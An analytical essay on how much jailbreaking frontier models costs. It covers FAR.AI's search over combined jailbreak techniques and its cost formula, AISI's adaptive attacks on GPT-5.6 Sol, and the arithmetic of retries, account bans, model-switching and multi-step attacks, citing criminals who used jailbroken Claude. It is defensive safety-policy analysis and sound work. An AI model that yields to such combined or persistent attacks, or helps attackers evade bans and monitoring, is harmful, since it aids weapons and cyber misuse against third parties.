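Most jailbreak attempts probably aren't made for money. The British survey found many people trying for fun or information, and the interviews include people who put in long hours because they were fascinated or worried. Paid jobs and prizes do seem to keep some of the most skilled people involved, but several of them had started before anybody paid them.

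These studies can't show whether the same is true of the people who do the most damage. Suppose that one in every thousand UK jailbreakers had a criminal purpose. A sample of 231 would then have a 79% chance of including none, even if everyone answered honestly. But one in eleven of the country's roughly 55 million adults is about five million jailbreakers, so about 5,000 of them would have a criminal purpose. A single capable offender can matter more than a very large number of harmless experiments, as with the criminal who used Claude against at least 17 organisations in a month.

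Serious offenders rarely volunteer for interviews, so even a better sample of ordinary users would include few of them. Criminologists sometimes get around this by interviewing people in prison, who have less to hide.

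## The cost of finding a jailbreak and whether it deters

Researchers can't interview most of the people safeguards are meant to stop, but they can estimate how much a jailbreak would cost those people. In July 2026, FAR.AI published cost estimates for four leading models: xAI's Grok 4.5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, a podcast interview with Gleave, calls the project the first systematic, head-to-head evaluation of the misuse safeguards that leading developers ship.

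### How FAR.AI calculated the cost

FAR.AI's testers collected 67 jailbreak techniques, most of them adapted from research papers, public code and online forums. Some techniques carry the forbidden request, while others add to it, change its form or follow up on the model's answer. They can be combined in more than 100 million ways. According to *AI Security Leaderboard*, the testers tried the same 1,500 combinations on every model, 1,000 of them random and 500 put together by one experienced red teamer.

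The researchers had 360 forbidden requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. To save money, they first tried each combination on eight requests in a domain. If it worked on at least half, they tried it on 24 more, and if it again worked on at least half, they ran it on all 72. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least three-quarters of the 72. An AI model graded the answers for compliance, relevance and harmful detail.

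FAR.AI's best-known figures are averages, calculated by dividing the money spent on the random search by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. The search found 63 on Grok, at about $58 each, and 18 on Gemini, at about $278 each. These figures imply that FAR.AI spent roughly $3,700 on Grok and $5,000 on Gemini.

A real attacker may need only one jailbreak, so FAR.AI also made a more detailed estimate of what it would cost to find one and confirm that it works:

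cost = c × [8 + s(103 − 8)] × (V / W) × R.

Here c is the average price of one attempt. The attacker screens each combination with 8 attempts and continues to 103 if it passes. The share of combinations that pass this screen is s. V is the number of combinations in the pool, and W is the sum of their probabilities of passing both stages, so the attacker has to try V/W combinations on average. R corrects for near-duplicates. It equals 1 if the working jailbreaks are all different and rises if many are variations on one idea, because an attacker who misses that idea misses them all.

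Suppose an attempt costs 5 cents, a tenth of combinations pass the screen, one in 50 passes both stages, and R is 2. The estimated cost is $0.05 × 17.5 × 50 × 2, or about $88. If a search finds nothing, W is close to zero and the formula gives no finite cost. FAR.AI then uses the rule of three, which sets W to about 3, and reports the result as a minimum.

| | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5 |
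|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | 63 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert combinations | 385 | 231 | 0 | 0 |
| Detailed estimate: chemical | $102 | $307 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |
| Detailed estimate: biological | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |
| Detailed estimate: radiological and nuclear | $136 | $393 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |
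| Detailed estimate: explosives | $164 | $316 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |
| Detailed estimate: cyber | $206 | $581 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |

### What the prices mean

On Grok, 77% of the expert's combinations were universal in at least one domain, compared with 6% of the random ones. Someone with the same experience would need only one or two tries, and so would spend even less than $58. Most other people would spend more, because FAR.AI assumes the attacker already has its software.

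FAR.AI says the cost varied more than a hundredfold, but the comparison of $58 with $14,200 mixes a simple average with a detailed estimate. In the detailed estimates alone, excluding biology, jailbreaking Sol or Fable 5 still cost at least 69 to 139 times as much as jailbreaking Grok and at least 24 to 46 times as much as jailbreaking Gemini.

The $14,200 minimum is the same wherever FAR.AI found nothing, including in biology on Grok. It therefore reflects the size of the search more than the strength of a particular model's defenses, and the true cost for Fable 5 could be $15,000 or $15 million. The minimum also applies to the average cost, so a lucky attacker could pay much less.

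The estimated cost of a jailbreak in a given domain also depends on the method. Cyber was Grok's cheapest domain by the simple average, at $24, but by the detailed estimate it was the most expensive of the four domains in which Grok failed. The order of the models is more reliable. Grok remained the cheapest to jailbreak, followed by Gemini, when FAR.AI varied its main assumptions.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* claims that an attack costing $58 drew harmful information out of Grok in every domain. The technical report doesn't support this. No combination was universal in biology on any of the four models, and jailbreaks from the random search tended to work in only one domain.

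The developers seem to have protected biology best. When FAR.AI sent the forbidden requests without any jailbreak, Google's systems rejected at least 97% of the biological ones before Gemini wrote anything, and xAI's rejected more than 80%, but neither company's systems rejected any of the cyber requests. Anthropic's rejected every request in all five domains, as expected given Fable 5's wide safety margin.

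Grading errors may explain part of the biology result. FAR.AI's staff checked 600 answers and found that the automated grader had missed 24% of successful jailbreaks overall and 33% in biology. If the grader missed a third of successes at random, a biological jailbreak that worked on every request would score about 67% on average and usually fail the test. The misses probably fell mostly on borderline answers, so an excellent jailbreak would lose fewer points. FAR.AI did find ten universal biological jailbreaks on the older Grok 4.3.

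Before publication, FAR.AI gave developers an unredacted version so they could correct errors and improve their security. The developers may since have fixed some of the weaknesses. The July results also don't cover newer models such as Gemini 4 Argon, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2.

### The Minimal Standard

FAR.AI published its results with a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. Under version 1.0, a model's safeguards should prevent any known or easily found version of the tested jailbreaks from reliably getting usable help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not meet this standard in July.

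FAR.AI recommends several defences, all of which other developers have described publicly. A company can monitor the model's hidden reasoning, which may reveal a harmful plan even when the user has asked for a disguised answer. It can also monitor the model's activations, put independent filters on requests and answers, and train the model to rank the developer's instructions above the user's. FAR.AI also recommends testing combinations of jailbreaks, since a model that resists two techniques separately may fail when they are used together.

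FAR.AI acknowledges that a model that meets the standard isn't necessarily secure. A developer could also pass by training a model against only these 67 techniques, though FAR.AI plans to revise the list, which would make this harder.

The standard is more useful for identifying bad safeguards. A developer can't reasonably blame the limits of current technology if random combinations of public techniques jailbreak its model for a few hundred dollars while competitors' models resist them all. FAR.AI attributes the strongest results to more than a year of work on layered defences, beginning with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and ChatGPT Agent that July.

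### Why AISI broke GPT-5.6 Sol and FAR.AI did not

FAR.AI tested GPT-5.6 Sol in the week of 13 July 2026, a few days after OpenAI disclosed that AISI had found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of its own tests. FAR.AI's and AISI's results also conflicted on GPT-5.5. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak of that model, although AISI had developed one in six hours.

The biggest difference is probably that AISI could study a failure and change its attack, while FAR.AI fixed its combinations in advance. FAR.AI excluded any method that repeatedly adjusts an attack to the target's replies, including AISI's automated attack, because such methods cost too much to repeat across hundreds of requests and combinations. It acknowledges that these methods can be particularly effective against the most robust models, where fixed attacks tend to stop making progress. Its test therefore left out the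 attacks most likely to break Sol and Fable 5.

AISI also had far better information because OpenAI had given it grey-box access, while FAR.AI used the ordinary API and judged the answers it received.

Skill matters too, and the word "expert" in FAR.AI's results can mislead. FAR.AI's red teamer chose combinations that had worked before, but had to spread them evenly over 23 main strategies and didn't tailor them to any one model. AISI's specialists could concentrate on one target and drop whatever failed.

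The pass marks may also differ. A jailbreak that worked on 60% of cyber requests would have failed FAR.AI's test, but OpenAI's summary doesn't give the share AISI required. AISI's test was harder in one respect, because some of its jailbreaks kept working through long hacking tasks, while FAR.AI sent only a single message and sometimes a scripted follow-up.

Finally, the two groups attacked different versions. AISI's reported rounds took place before launch, and OpenAI then tried to fix the jailbreaks it had received. FAR.AI tested the released product. But AISI expected further testing to find similar jailbreaks, so the fixes are unlikely to explain the whole difference.

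The two results are compatible. Sol resisted a broad set of cheap, fixed attacks but not well-informed specialists. If one of AISI's jailbreaks took ten hours of work at $200 an hour, it cost $2,000 in labour, far less than FAR.AI's minimum of $14,200, which applies to someone who keeps trying random combinations from FAR.AI's collection. Nobody has published the cost for a skilled outsider who adapts but has no inside information, which would be most relevant to serious criminals.

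### What persistence achieves

A jailbreak that rarely works can still succeed if the attacker keeps trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were 0.5%, for example, the probability of at least one success in 500 attempts would be 1 − 0.995⁵⁰⁰, or about 92%.

If the provider has a 2% chance of closing the account after each failure, each attempt has a 0.005 probability of success and a 0.995 × 0.02 = 0.0199 probability of ending in a ban. The chance that the user succeeds before being banned is 0.005 / (0.005 + 0.0199), or about 20%. On average, it takes about 40 attempts to reach either a success or a ban.

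Someone with one account therefore fails four times out of five, but someone who can open new accounts needs five on average and has an 89% chance of succeeding with ten. The table shows how these figures change if the provider blocks more attempts or bans users sooner.

| Success per attempt | Chance of a ban after each failure | Success per account | Accounts needed on average |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
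| 0.5% | 2% | 20% | 5 |
| 0.5% | 10% | 4.8% | 21 |
| 0.05% | 2% | 2.4% | 41 |
| 0.05% | 10% | 0.5% | 201 |

Better classifiers and faster bans make each other more effective. But faster bans also lock out more innocent customers, and all of these numbers are less daunting to an attacker with many stolen or fraudulent accounts.

Real attempts aren't independent. Suppose that one jailbreak in 20 works a tenth of the time and the other 19 never work. The average success rate is 0.5%, but someone who picks one jailbreak at random and repeats it 500 times has only about a 5% chance of success, rather than the 92% they would have if the attempts were independent. FAR.AI found that repeating requests without a jailbreak achieved little. Of 360 requests sent ten times each, Grok answered 15 at least once, Gemini and Sol answered one each, and Fable 5 answered none.

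Attackers who learn from each refusal can succeed more often than they would with independent attempts. Cisco tested 15 closed models with single prompts and with longer conversations, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026). In the longer conversations, the success rate rose from about 3% to nearly 25% on GPT-5.4 and from about 18% to 73% on Gemini 3 Pro. Each conversation included about five attacks, and five independent attempts would have produced success rates of only about 13% and 63%. This comparison is rough, since the attacks in the two tests may have differed in quality. Amazon's three Nova models resisted attacks better in conversations than with single prompts, so persistence doesn't help against every model.

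### Comparing the cost with the gain

A rational attacker would look for a jailbreak only if the expected gain exceeded the expected cost. The cost includes time, accounts and the risk of punishment. The gain is what the jailbroken model adds to what the attacker could already do, multiplied by the number of times they can use the jailbreak before the developer fixes it.

In the example with a 0.5% success rate and a 2% chance of a ban, an attacker needs 200 attempts and five accounts on average. If an attempt takes three minutes and an account costs $20, the attacker spends ten hours and $100.

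A hobbyist may enjoy the ten hours spent looking for a jailbreak, and if so, that time is a benefit. The main deterrent is the risk of a ban, since many hobbyists presumably use an account in their own name and don't want to lose it. Those who stop after one ban have only a 20% chance of success. Having to pay $14,200 in fees would stop nearly all hobbyists.

**An extortionist** who values his time at $50 an hour spends $600 in total on finding a jailbreak. Suppose he demands $75,000, the low end of the range in Anthropic's 2025 extortion case, and the jailbroken model raises the share of victims who pay from 10% to 11%. He gains an average of $750 per victim, so one victim is enough to cover the cost. If the jailbreak cost $14,200, he would need 19. The criminal in Anthropic's case attacked at least 17 organisations in about a month, so the higher cost would deter someone like him only if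 the jailbreak stopped working within weeks or a weaker model served him nearly as well.

A state group might assign four specialists to spend three months looking for a jailbreak. At $10,000 a month each, they would cost $120,000, which is little for a government that wants access to foreign networks. The group may worry more about exposure, because the provider's logs could reveal its targets and methods. The Chinese group that attacked about 30 organisations used Claude anyway, perhaps because it thought the benefit was worth the risk or expected not to be noticed.

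These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a price that deters hobbyists may not deter the people who can do the most damage. OpenAI seems to take a similar view, since one aim of its cyber safeguards is to stop moderately skilled individuals and small groups with few resources from attacking poorly defended targets on a large scale.

People can also use a jailbreak that someone else found. A seller can recover $14,200 from 142 customers who pay $100 each, and Lin and colleagues estimated that WormGPT took in about that much in a month in 2023. FAR.AI warns that its figures measure how hard a jailbreak is to find, not what a buyer would pay. Once a jailbreak is published, others can use it almost for free until the developer blocks it. Gleave and Barton-Cooper say that companies can usually block a jailbreak once they know about it, so quick reporting can deter attackers by giving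 them less time to profit.

### Moving to a weaker model

An attacker who can choose any model has to pay only for the cheapest jailbreak. In FAR.AI's July results that was about $58, and making Anthropic's Fable 5 ten times as secure would not have changed it. FAR.AI describes the search for a weak model as a race in which the attacker may find one, settle for a less serious crime, or attract enough attention to get caught. But each company sees only the attempts on its own models, so an attacker who spreads attempts over several companies is harder to notice.

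This argument applies only to tasks the weakest model can do. An attacker who needs an ability that only Fable 5 has must spend what it takes to jailbreak Fable 5. In biology, switching among the four models FAR.AI tested wouldn't have helped, since its search found no universal jailbreak for any of them.

Real users do switch models, as the bird flu researcher and Zhipu did in Anthropic's reports. FAR.AI's testers did something similar for a lawful purpose, using a jailbroken copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model, to help write the forbidden requests and produce sample answers. They also had open-weight models rate the requests because closed ones often refused.

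Open-weight models are the hardest part of the problem, since no provider can enforce safeguards or bans on a private copy. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies reported much less progress in protecting these models than in protecting closed ones. An attacker who switches to an open-weight model does lose some capability. In December 2025, AISI estimated that open models were four to eight months behind closed ones. If that gap persists, the attacker will have to wait that long for an open-weight model to match a new closed one.

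Safeguards on closed models may delay attackers more than they deter them. In cybersecurity, a delay of several months can help if defenders use it to find and fix the flaws an attacker would exploit. It helps less if defenders don't know what to fix, or if an open-weight model can already do everything the attacker wants.

### Whether long operations multiply the cost

OpenAI argues that the cost of a long cyberattack "increases exponentially" if each step needs a separate jailbreak. Whether this is true depends on what happens after a failure.

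Suppose an operation has 100 steps and the attacker has a 50% chance of getting past the safeguards on each attempt at a step. If every failure forces the attacker to start over from the first step, the operation has practically no chance of success. If the attacker can simply retry the failed step, the operation takes about 200 attempts on average, and that number grows in proportion to the number of steps.

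Bans can make the growth exponential again. If each failure carries a 2% chance of a ban, the attacker has about a 98% chance of completing each step before losing the account, and about a 14% chance of completing all 100. If the chance of a ban is 10%, the chance of completing all 100 steps falls to about one in 14,000. But this assumes that a ban ends the operation. An attacker who saves the work and resumes with a new account would expect about 100 failures in total, and therefore about two bans at the 2% rate or ten at the 10% rate.

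OpenAI's argument is therefore strongest when a new account is hard to get or the work is hard to resume, and weakest against someone with a universal jailbreak, who doesn't need a separate one for each step. For that reason, OpenAI concentrates on blocking universal jailbreaks, though AISI found some that kept working throughout long tasks. OpenAI makes a more cautious version of the argument for biology, hypothesising that an attacker would need help with one problem after another, so frequent refusals or bans would slow the project considerably.

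Long operations also give the provider more chances to notice a pattern. For example, the espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 went on long enough to trigger the company's detection systems, but by then the group had already broken into a handful of its targets.
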